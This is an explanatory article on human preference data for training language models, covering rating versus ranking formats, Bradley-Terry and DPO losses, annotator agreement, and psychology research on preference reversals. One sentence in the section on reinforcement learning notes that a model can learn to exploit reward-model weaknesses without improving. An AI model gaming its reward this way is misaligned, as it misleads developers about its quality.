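# Annotator expertise, label noise and the disagreement between ratings and rankings in human preference data

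## How human judgements become training data for language models

Human preference data are records of what people thought of a language model's answers. A person, called an annotator, reads a prompt and one or more model responses, then either scores each response on a fixed scale (a rating) or says which of two is better (a ranking). Developers then train models to produce more of what annotators favoured. Annotators differ in skill and make mistakes, and the same person may give one response a higher rating but rank the other first, so the quality of the trained model depends on how well the data reflect people's actual judgements.

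Human judgements enter late in training. A model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and then learns from example answers that people have written, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, developers go further because good example answers are expensive to write, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to pin down in a single correct answer. Comparing two candidate answers is often much easier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore collect comparisons, learn a scoring rule from them, and adjust the model until its answers score well.

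### One prompt, two responses, two formats

The survey's running example comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), for which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. One participant asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

Suppose an annotator rates each answer separately from 1 to 7, and gives the Zuma answer a 2 and the Ramaphosa answer a 6. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both formats for the same responses, and their recipe for ratings is simple. They first rescale the ratings to lie between 0 and 1. If 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1, the two answers get targets of about 0.17 and 0.83. A scoring model $f$ reads the prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and puts out a number, which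 the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes into the same range. Training then minimises the squared error between this output and the rescaled rating $a'$, averaged over all rated responses:

$$L_{\text{rating}} = \big(\sigma(f(x,y)) - a'(x,y)\big)^2$$

An untrained model that outputs 0.5 for both answers has a squared error of about 0.11 on each. Training lowers the Zuma answer's score and raises the Ramaphosa answer's score, and either change could happen without the other.

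In the ranking format the annotator sees both answers together and picks the second. The record now holds a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and no amounts. Getting scores out of such records takes an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of ranking competitors from paired comparisons:

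$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score, or reward, of a response. With equal scores each response has a 50% chance of being the annotator's choice; a lead of 1 raises the leader's chance to 73% and a lead of 2 to 88%. (Some versions multiply the lead by a rationality parameter, a number for how reliably a given annotator picks the better response.) Training maximises the probability of the choices that annotators actually made, which amounts to minimising the log-loss:

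$$L_{\text{ranking}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the model already scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points higher than the other, the loss on this pair is 0.13. If the annotator had clicked the wrong button, the loss would be 2.13.

These formulas depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no probability. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can therefore identify differences between rewards but not their absolute level. The rating model's scores do have an absolute level, with an output of 0.83 corresponding to roughly 6 out of 7. Researchers can also derive a ranking from ratings by comparing the two numbers, but not the reverse. Kirk and colleagues give this as one reason they had participants score every response with a slider.

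The two losses handle ties differently. If the annotator gives both answers a 5, the rating loss uses both, each with a target of 0.67, and the model learns that both are fairly good. If the annotator says "equal" on the ranking screen, the ranking loss has no chosen response to use, so Bansal and colleagues delete all such pairs before training on rankings.

Other developers give annotators no option to record a tie. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators first rate each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities and then choose among six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They left out a middle grade so that annotators would not avoid choosing, though annotators could still declare neither response valid. Averaging across annotators produced ties anyway. If two annotators slightly favour the first response and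 a third slightly favours the second, for example, the rounded mean is zero, which counts as a tie. Wang and colleagues excluded these ties, which made up 22% of the samples, from training, along with a further 10% of tasks on which the annotators' grades lay too far apart. The ranking loss is therefore computed on a subset of the pairs that annotators saw, in which the clearer cases are overrepresented.

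Most of the grading goes unused in training. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on rankings reduced to chosen and rejected responses, and keeps ratings as extra information.

### From scores to a trained model

The scoring model in both recipes is called a reward model. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that produces a single number. The rest of the network supplies a long list of features of the prompt and response, and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. A response in a preference dataset is typically compared with only one other response, once. Its score therefore depends on what the network has learned from similar responses, and no repeat comparison will correct a wrong label. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based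 Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with the public Chatbot Arena, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, so its probabilities can be inaccurate without harming the final choice.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model produces n responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. Bansal and colleagues used this method to compare ratings with rankings, since they could keep the same language model and swap a reward model trained on ratings for one trained on rankings. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that high-scoring responses become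 more likely. It usually includes a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the model may otherwise learn to produce responses that exploit weaknesses in the reward model without being any better.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal, high reward with a penalty for drift, and noted that its best solution has a known form. The ideal model $\pi$ takes the starting model's probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for each response and multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, up to a constant for each prompt, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty (and has nothing to do with the annotators). Read backwards, this says that the reward of a response is $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends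 only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula that term cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO training step makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so, and the step is larger when the model orders the pair wrongly. DPO is much easier to run than reinforcement learning, but it keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption. It also needs a winner and a loser in every pair, so anyone with ratings must first convert them into pairs and decide how to handle ties.

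### Sparse and dense feedback

A ranking between two responses carries at most one bit of information if ties are excluded, however long the responses are. A rating from 1 to 7 carries somewhat more, but neither format shows which sentence pleased or annoyed the annotator. Bansal and colleagues therefore call both formats sparse feedback. In dense feedback, an annotator may mark single words or sentences as good or bad, or write a critique. Lambert describes these alternatives as richer but harder to collect, and says developers seldom use them extensively.

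More detailed annotations do not automatically make better reward models. Wang and colleagues asked their annotators to write down why they preferred a response, and trained one model to generate these justifications before predicting the preferred response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The same kind of model trained to predict only the preferred response scored 90.0, and plain Bradley-Terry training reached 91.5. The comparison covers only one way of using written reasons, on one base model, and others may do better, but it helps explain why sparse labels have remained the standard training data.

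### Agreement and chance

Agreement between two annotators is the share of pairs on which they give the same answer, out of those they both label. It was 72% for the dataset behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project on summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 72.6% for the annotators who produced its training data and 77.3% for a separate group who had not taken the screening test. Since the unscreened group agreed more often, agreement evidently differs from skill, at least as that test measured it.

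These percentages look better than they are, since two people who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement $p_o$, subtracts the agreement $p_e$ to be expected by luck, and divides by the most that luck left to be gained:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two annotators judge 100 pairs and both pick response A on 40 and response B on 30, they agree on 70% of the pairs. Suppose the first annotator picked A 60 times in all and the second 50 times. Choosing independently at those rates, they would be expected to both pick A on 30 pairs (0.6 × 0.5) and both pick B on 20 (0.4 × 0.5), for 50% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.4. If both annotators instead picked B 90% of the time, perhaps because B always came from a stronger model, and agreed on 86 pairs, chance agreement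 would be 82%. Kappa would then fall to 0.22 even though raw agreement had risen.

Weighted kappa measures agreement on graded answers, counting large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.489 for their raw rankings. It rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three most similar labels for each task and dropped tasks with a wide spread, and to 0.878 when they also dropped the zeros. A kappa computed after such cleaning describes agreement on the remaining pairs and labels, and is weak evidence of how far people agree on the task.

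Raw agreement percentages from different papers are hard to compare. For example, Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement on rankings between one annotator and the majority of three others, but they allowed "equal" as an answer and gave half credit when only one side chose it.

### One label per pair, and no name

Most preference datasets lack the information needed to compute any of these figures. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) observe that the major public datasets either use one annotator per item or merge several annotators' labels into one. Kirk and colleagues list missing annotator IDs among the gaps that led them to build PRISM.

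Money is part of the explanation, since a second opinion on a pair costs as much as a first opinion on a new one. Researchers in language processing also long assumed that every item has one correct label and that dissent is noise, so a majority vote seemed to lose nothing. The loss functions above do not require merging labels, since each annotator's label could enter training as a separate example. Privacy is another reason. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 annotators, with a median of 67 comparisons each, and states the aim that nobody should be able to trace the data to an individual. PRISM attaches a pseudonymous ID to every rating, which permits most checks, though Kirk and colleagues concede that privacy risks remain. The rest of the explanation is commercial secrecy. According to Lambert, contracts with the firms that supply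 annotators often restrict release. In *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Chalkidis went through the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found little on how developers select and train their annotators.

When a preference dataset records only a chosen and a rejected response for each pair, a three-to-two split among five annotators looks the same as unanimous agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines this hidden disagreement in two datasets, which was possible only because their creators still had the individual labels and supported their release. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

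Without annotator IDs, researchers cannot tell whether odd labels come from a few careless people or from everyone occasionally. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares two ways for a company to monitor annotators when no item has a true answer: checking their work against an expert's or against their own earlier answers. Both require the company to know who gave each label. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) did the second kind of check, using the IDs in PRISM to find similar prompts rated by the same person. The median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. Without IDs, this inconsistency would look like disagreement between different people.

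### When the annotator is a model

Many labels now come from models rather than people. Chalkidis describes a shift from large human-made datasets towards data that models generate, including judgements of other models' responses. One attraction is the lower price. Bansal and colleagues paid 150 dollars for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 600 dollars for 46,500 rankings. They trained their reward models on these labels alone because human labels on that scale were too expensive.

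Labels from language models raise the same questions as labels from human annotators. The order of the responses can sway a model, so Bansal and colleagues asked for each ranking twice, swapping the responses the second time, and recorded a tie when the model's preference changed. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data automatically, different language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate among human annotators. That may reflect better judgement, or only similar training. Models' agreement with humans also depends on which humans they are compared with. In a test on 209 items in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), labels from a pipeline built on GPT-4 matched those of trained in-house annotators 64% of the time and those of annotators hired from the general public 44% of the time.

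## What a rating measures and what a ranking measures

A rating depends on the response and on how the annotator uses the scale. On a seven-point scale, one annotator keeps the 7 for perfect answers, while another gives it to any answer without an obvious mistake. A ranking removes this difference, because someone who scores everything high still has to pick one response over the other. But a ranking doesn't record how much better the preferred response is or whether either one is good, so two useless answers and two excellent ones can produce the same record.

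### Strict and lenient annotators

Suppose a strict annotator and a lenient one rate responses A, B and C on a scale from 1 to 7. Both think that C is better than B, and B better than A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Lenient annotator | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Average if both score everything | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Average if the strict one scores only B and C, and the lenient one only A and B | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |

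When both annotators score every response, the averages come out in the right order, but C leads B by only half as much as B leads A. The lenient annotator had already given B a 7, the top score, so C could only tie with B, even though a ranking would have recorded the preference for C. When each annotator scores only two responses, the averages put A one point above C, although both annotators prefer C to A. That lead comes entirely from which annotator scored which responses. The same error can occur anywhere in a dataset with one annotator per item.

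The usual fix is to subtract each annotator's average score from each of their scores. With the partial scores in the last row, this gives A −0.5, B 0 and C 0.5, which is the right order. This requires annotator IDs, works badly if some annotators received better responses than others, and cannot undo the tie at 7. It also fails when each annotator scores only one response, because every score then becomes zero.

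*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers this extreme case. Two reviewers each score a different item, assigned at random, and their scales may differ in any way. The scores still contain some information about which item is better, but it would be lost if we kept only the order of each person's scores, as many researchers do when scales differ. If the strict annotator gets C and the lenient one gets A, the scores are 5 and 6, and A wrongly leads by 1. If they swap, the scores are 7 for C and 3 for A, and C rightly leads by 4. Always trusting the higher score would therefore be right half the time. But the correct lead is larger than the wrong one whenever both annotators prefer C, because the difference between the leads (4 − 1) equals the sum of the annotators' own gaps between C and A (2 + 1). A rule that trusts the higher score more often when the gap is large will therefore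 beat guessing, though perhaps only slightly.

Rankings can also show how large the gap in quality between two responses is, but only because annotators are inconsistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response wins more often when the gap is larger, so its win rate over repeated comparisons indicates the size of the gap. If annotators always picked the better response, it would win every comparison whether the gap was small or large.

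### When comparing beats scoring

Asking people to compare items may yield more information than asking them to rate each one, even though anyone can turn ratings into an order afterwards. The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, states that no manipulation of data can add information to it, so an order derived from ratings can't contain more information than the ratings themselves. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) pointed out that this limit applies to people's own comparisons only if they compare two items by silently scoring each and subtracting.

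*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives revised figures for seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 100 workers to give either numbers or comparisons, then turned the numbers into comparisons. Direct comparisons were wrong less often than those derived from numbers for the areas of circles (6% against 17%), the pitch of piano notes (20% against 29%), people's ages (13% against 17%), distances between cities (17% against 20%) and numbers of spelling mistakes (40% against 42%). The other two tasks had no true answer, so the researchers counted disagreements between workers instead. Workers who compared directly disagreed less about the relevance of search images (31% against 35%) but more about advertising taglines (44% against 42%). These two tasks are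 the most like judging a model's responses, and on them the advantage of direct comparison is small and inconsistent.

Workers finished the comparison version faster in all seven tasks, often in little more than half the time. But that version showed the items in pairs, so it probably required fewer answers.

To work out which format gives better final estimates, Shah and colleagues use one noise model for each. Item $j$ has a true score $w_j$, and the annotator's answer is

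$$\text{rating: } y = w_j + \varepsilon_c, \quad \varepsilon_c \sim N(0, \sigma_c^2)$$

$$\text{comparison: } y = \operatorname{sign}(w_j - w_k + \varepsilon), \quad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The comparison formula is the Thurstone model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Shah and colleagues take their experiments as evidence that $\sigma$ is usually smaller than $\sigma_c$. However, an order derived from two ratings contains two rating errors, whose difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, so fewer mistakes in direct comparison imply only that $\sigma$ is below about $1.4\,\sigma_c$.

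Now suppose there are $d$ items and a budget of $n$ judgements. If annotators rate each item $n/d$ times, the average rating has an expected squared error of $\sigma_c^2\, d/n$. With 10 responses, 200 ratings and $\sigma_c = 1$, that is 0.05 per response. For comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, Shah and colleagues bound the error of the best possible method, in the worst case over all true scores between $-B$ and $B$:

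$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} \;\le\; \text{error per item} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma}\right)\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, and $\kappa$ is the chance that an item at the top of the scale beats one at the bottom, multiplied by the chance that the top item loses. $\kappa$ never exceeds 0.25. As outcomes become predictable, $\kappa$ approaches zero and the upper bound grows very large, because a nearly certain result gives little information about the size of a gap.

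Both errors shrink in proportion to $d/n$, so once there are enough judgements, which format is preferable depends only on the noise levels and $B$. Comparisons are certain to have the smaller error if $5\sigma^2/\kappa^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and ratings are certain to have it if $0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2$. Almost every realistic case meets neither condition. With $B = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, for example, the guarantee for comparisons requires $\sigma_c$ to be above 100, although the true scores span only 2 points. Because the theorem establishes that a threshold exists but locates it only loosely, Shah and colleagues recommend a pilot in which developers measure the noise by collecting a few judgements in each format on items with known answers.

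They also estimated scores from their own data, repeatedly drawing five workers from each group. Comparisons had a lower squared error than ratings for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and the two were about equal for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons recovered the order better in both tasks. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.513 against 0.304 for the notes and 0.277 against 0.129 for spelling. The gap was widest for city distances, 0.547 against 0.085, but this result is doubtful. The 2014 paper reports that ratings put 46% of the distance pairs in the wrong order and the 2015 paper reports 20%, yet both give the same tau of 0.085, which fits 46% much better.

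The accuracy of estimates from comparisons also depends on which pairs are compared. According to Shah and colleagues, comparing each item only with its neighbours in a chain multiplies the worst-case error by at least a factor proportional to $d$, relative to comparing all pairs. The results also depend on the assumed formula. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) drops it and assumes little more than that better items tend to win. Under this weaker assumption, some sets of comparisons are insufficient even with unlimited data, although they link every item. Suppose A and B are each compared only with C, and the better item in any pair wins 75% of the time. If A and B are both better than C, each beats it 75% of the time, so the results can't show which of the two is better. Under Bradley-Terry, the stronger of the two would beat C more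 often.

### When the question changes the answer

Psychologists have found conflicts between ratings and rankings that do not average out. Neither noise model explains them, because both assume that each item has one true score, which annotators report with more or less error. Under that assumption, ratings and rankings would conflict only by chance, and averaging enough of each would give the same order.

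In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 male students pairs of bets with roughly equal expected value. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet they would rather play, and about an hour later named the lowest price they would accept for each one. They chose the safe bet 51% of the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the risky bet. When they chose the risky bet, they put a higher price on the safe one only 6% of the time.

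Random error cannot explain such a lopsided result. Let $p$ be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose that students slip at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Write $a$ for the share of answers that favour the safe bet in both tasks, $d$ for the share that favour the risky bet in both, and $b$ and $c$ for the two kinds of conflict. The error rates then cancel out:

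$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

The left side cannot exceed 0.25, but the paper's three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested the closest possible case, $p = 0.5$, in which both kinds of conflict should be equally common, and rejected it in all three experiments.

Their explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards too little, whereas people who choose between bets can compare them feature by feature. In the second experiment, 66 students judged 49 pairs. The difference between the possible losses correlated at 0.82 with choices of the safe bet but showed no such correlation with prices. The ratio of the possible winnings correlated at 0.55 with higher prices for the risky bet but did not correlate with choices.

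In earlier work, however, the same two psychologists had found that ratings of attractiveness mostly followed the probabilities, as choices did, while prices followed the payoffs. The experiments with bets therefore show that the way a question is asked can change which features affect the answer, but they do not show that a rating from 1 to 7 will conflict with a choice.

Research on the prominence effect provides evidence closer to ratings. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) compared choice with matching, a task in which people see two options with one number missing and fill in the value that would make both equally attractive. For example, in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) asked how many male patients a medical project would have to save to be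 as attractive as another project. The number a person fills in implies which option they should choose if the missing value is higher or lower. Tversky and colleagues found that the more important attribute carries more weight in choice than in matching. One plausible reason is that someone choosing between two answers can decide on the grounds that one is more accurate, without working out how much accuracy a friendlier tone is worth.

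*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* adds rating scales to the comparison. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when choosing than when matching, and ratings fell in between. So people seem to weigh attributes differently when rating than when choosing, but the difference is smaller than the one between choosing and matching.

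### Judging alone or side by side

Annotators often rate responses one at a time but always rank them together, so ratings and rankings may conflict because of what annotators can see rather than the type of answer they give. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) always asked for a price in dollars and varied only whether people saw one option or both. He asked 116 students what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the small one or $20 for the large one. Those who saw both offered more for the large one. The evidence for a difference between the two groups that saw only one dictionary was weak (p = 0.1), but the reversal between seeing one and seeing both was clear (p < 0.001).

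Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. An attribute that is hard to judge alone has more influence when people can compare options. In another study, 112 students set salaries for two programmers, one with better grades and one with far more experience in an unfamiliar programming language. The candidate with better grades got the higher salary when each student saw only one candidate, but the more experienced candidate got a slightly higher salary when students saw both.

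The best evidence for the explanation is that Hsee could remove the reversal by telling students the usual range of one attribute. He described two CD players to 202 students. One had lower sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Students who saw only one player offered more for the one with the larger capacity, while students who saw both offered more for the one with the cleaner sound. When he added that distortion usually ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%, both groups offered more for the player with the cleaner sound. Guidelines that describe a typical 3 and a typical 6 may help raters in the same way.

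When people judge options separately, they can even favour one that is worse in every respect that matters. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes judged a set of 24 intact dishes more favourably than a set that had the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies that found reversals between joint and separate evaluation, and explained the reversals in the same way.

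When annotators see a single answer from a language model, they can easily judge its tone and layout but often struggle to spot omissions and factual errors. An annotator who knows nothing about South African politics might give "Jacob Zuma" a decent rating, but if another answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, the same annotator can see that one of the two must be wrong. Side-by-side judgement is not always better, though, because chatbot users normally see one answer, and a comparison may give weight to a difference they would never notice.

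### Do reversals survive money and experience?

Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their third experiment to rule out the possibility that students answered carelessly because they had nothing at stake. Fourteen students played the bets for real money, with winnings of up to $8. They made each choice and set each price three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. They still priced the risky bet higher 56% of the time after choosing the safe one, and priced the safe bet higher 11% of the time after choosing the risky one. The 56% rate is lower than the 83% in the first experiment, but the sample was small and the instructions had changed along with the incentives.

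The kind of price also affected how often preferences reversed. When the 66 students in the second experiment stated the most they would pay for a bet, instead of the least they would sell it for, the rate of the main reversal fell to 51% and the rate of the opposite one rose to 27%. Selling prices for the risky bets had averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, while buying prices were close to it.

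Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the fourteen students and pressed them to resolve the conflict. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after the experimenter showed how he could keep trading bets with them and take points in every round. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected their real feelings. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study with casino patrons in Las Vegas and found that people with gambling experience also reversed their preferences, for bets with negative as well as positive expected value.

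Another reply is that the reversals are real but have a different cause. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* varied the task (choosing or pricing) separately from the setting (one gamble at a time or both). In both tasks, people favoured the riskier gambles when they judged each gamble alone and the safer ones when they saw the gambles together. If that holds in general, the reversals came more from what people saw than from how they answered, and scoring two responses on one screen should remove much of the conflict between ratings and rankings. Gambles have only a few numerical features, though, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to long prose answers.

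### Formats between rating and ranking

In side-by-side scoring, the simplest compromise, the annotator sees both responses and scores each one, as in Hsee's joint condition. This keeps an absolute score for each response and makes it easier to judge attributes that are hard to judge in isolation. Subtracting one score from the other cancels out an annotator's leniency, but two responses can still tie at the top of the scale, and averages across annotators still mix strict and lenient scores.

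Another option is to ask annotators how strongly they prefer their choice, as Wang and colleagues did with six grades from "much better" to "much worse". Shah and colleagues model such an answer as $y = w_j - w_k + \varepsilon$, so the annotator reports the size of the gap as well as its sign. An annotator's general leniency cancels out, but two people may still mean different things by "much better". In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, judgements of strength behaved like choices rather than like matching, which suggests that a graded ranking emphasises the same things as an ordinary ranking. Even a strong preference may be contradicted by the same person's answer in another format. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students also marked how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, from 1 to 4. The average strength for choices of the safe bet was 3.10 when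 the students' later prices contradicted the choice and 3.06 when the prices agreed with it.

In best-worst choice, the annotator sees several responses and picks the best and the worst. With four responses this settles five of the six possible pairs, all except the one between the two in the middle, whereas picking only the best settles three. The five results come from one reading by one person, so a mistake about the best response can corrupt three of them at once. Shah and colleagues analysed the simpler task of picking the best of $m$ items. A common formula for it is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to larger sets:

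$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{w_i}}{e^{w_1} + \dots + e^{w_m}}$$

Showing more items changes only the constant in the error bound, and the error still scales as $d/n$. Larger sets also make each choice noisier, because people can hold only a limited amount in mind at once. Shah and colleagues cite advice to show at most seven options, and the practical limit is presumably lower for responses several paragraphs long.

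## How often ratings and rankings disagree

The experiments with bets, dictionaries and piano notes show that ratings and rankings can conflict. Bansal and colleagues measured how often they do when annotators judge a language model's responses, in a study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. The two formats disagreed about 60% of the time, both for people and for a language model acting as annotator. In most of these disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other did not. Opposite preferences were much rarer, and it isn't possible to determine from the study how many of them came from the format and how many from ordinary error.

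### How the study worked

Bansal and colleagues had Alpaca-7B, a small language model trained to follow instructions, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. They limited responses to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so some break off mid-sentence. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, rated responses one at a time from 1 to 7 and, in separate queries, ranked pairs of responses to the same instruction. About 42,000 pairs received labels in both formats.

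For the human part, the researchers randomly sampled 500 of the ranked pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the 1,000 responses individually or ranked the 500 pairs, with four workers on each item. The researchers then combined three workers' answers into one label, presumably with the same method as in their analysis of agreement, where they used a majority vote for rankings and a rounded average for ratings.

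To compare the formats, they convert the two ratings of a pair, $a_1$ and $a_2$, into an implied ranking $h$. It is "response 1" if $a_1 > a_2$, "response 2" if $a_1 < a_2$, and "equal" if the ratings are the same. With $r$ for the ranking that annotators gave directly, each pair scores

$$C = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r = h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and format consistency is the average of $C$ over all pairs. If both responses got a 5 and the direct ranking was "response 1", the pair counts as inconsistent, just as it would if the ratings had favoured response 2.

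The results that Bansal and colleagues report for GPT-3.5-Turbo, as shares of all pairs, were:

| | Ranking: response 1 | Ranking: response 2 | Ranking: equal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: response 1 | 7.4% | 4.5% | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| Ratings: response 2 | 4.4% | 6.9% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| Ratings: equal | 14.7% | 15.0% | 27.7% | 57.4% |
| Total | 26.5% | 26.4% | 47.1% | |

And for the human annotators:

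| | Ranking: response 1 | Ranking: response 2 | Ranking: equal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: response 1 | 13.1% | 7.8% | 8.2% | 29.1% |
| Ratings: response 2 | 6.4% | 14.2% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
| Ratings: equal | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.3% | 40.8% |
| Total | 32.0% | 37.1% | 30.9% | |

The diagonals add up to a format consistency of 42% for the model and 40.6% for the humans, so ratings and rankings disagree on 58% and 59.4% of pairs, respectively. The paper's introduction swaps these two disagreement rates. This looks like a mistake, since the appendix also lists 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

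### What the 60% consists of

The next table regroups the cells. The sums are arithmetic from the two tables above and do not appear in the paper.

| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Tie in the rankings only | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Opposite preferences | 8.9% | 14.2% |

About 85% of the model's disagreements and 76% of the humans' are pairs that tie in one format but not the other. In the rest, the two formats give opposite preferences. The difference matters for training because a one-format tie appears in only one of the two ranking datasets, while a pair with opposite preferences appears in both, with the labels swapped.

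Among the pairs with a preference in both formats, ratings and rankings agreed on 61.6% for the model and 65.8% for the humans, compared with 50% by chance. A developer who built one dataset from human rankings and another from human ratings would therefore find opposite labels on about a third of the pairs that appeared in both. This conflict is still serious, but it affects 14% of all pairs rather than 60%.

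Kappa, which corrects for chance, is very low when all three verdicts count, at about 0.06 for the model and 0.11 for the humans. Chance alone would give a consistency of 38.3% for the model and 33.0% for the humans, given how often each format produced each verdict, and the observed figures are only slightly higher. Even perfectly aligned annotators could have reached only about 90% consistency in either table, because the ratings tied more often than the rankings. If pairs with a tie in either format are excluded, kappa rises to about 0.23 for the model and 0.32 for the humans.

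A tie in one format also barely predicts a tie in the other. When GPT-3.5-Turbo gave two responses the same rating, it also tied them in its rankings 48% of the time, compared with 47% across all pairs. For humans, the figures are 33% and 31%. If ties marked pairs of equally good responses, ties in the two formats would coincide far more often.

### Where the ties come from

Tied ratings are common because annotators used only a small part of the scale. About 80% of the responses got more than 4 out of 7. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most of them a 5 or a 6 and gave a 7 in fewer than 5% of cases, while humans gave many 7s. An annotator who used only two scores, equally often and at random, would tie half of all pairs. The responses were also similar, since one small model wrote all five answers to each instruction.

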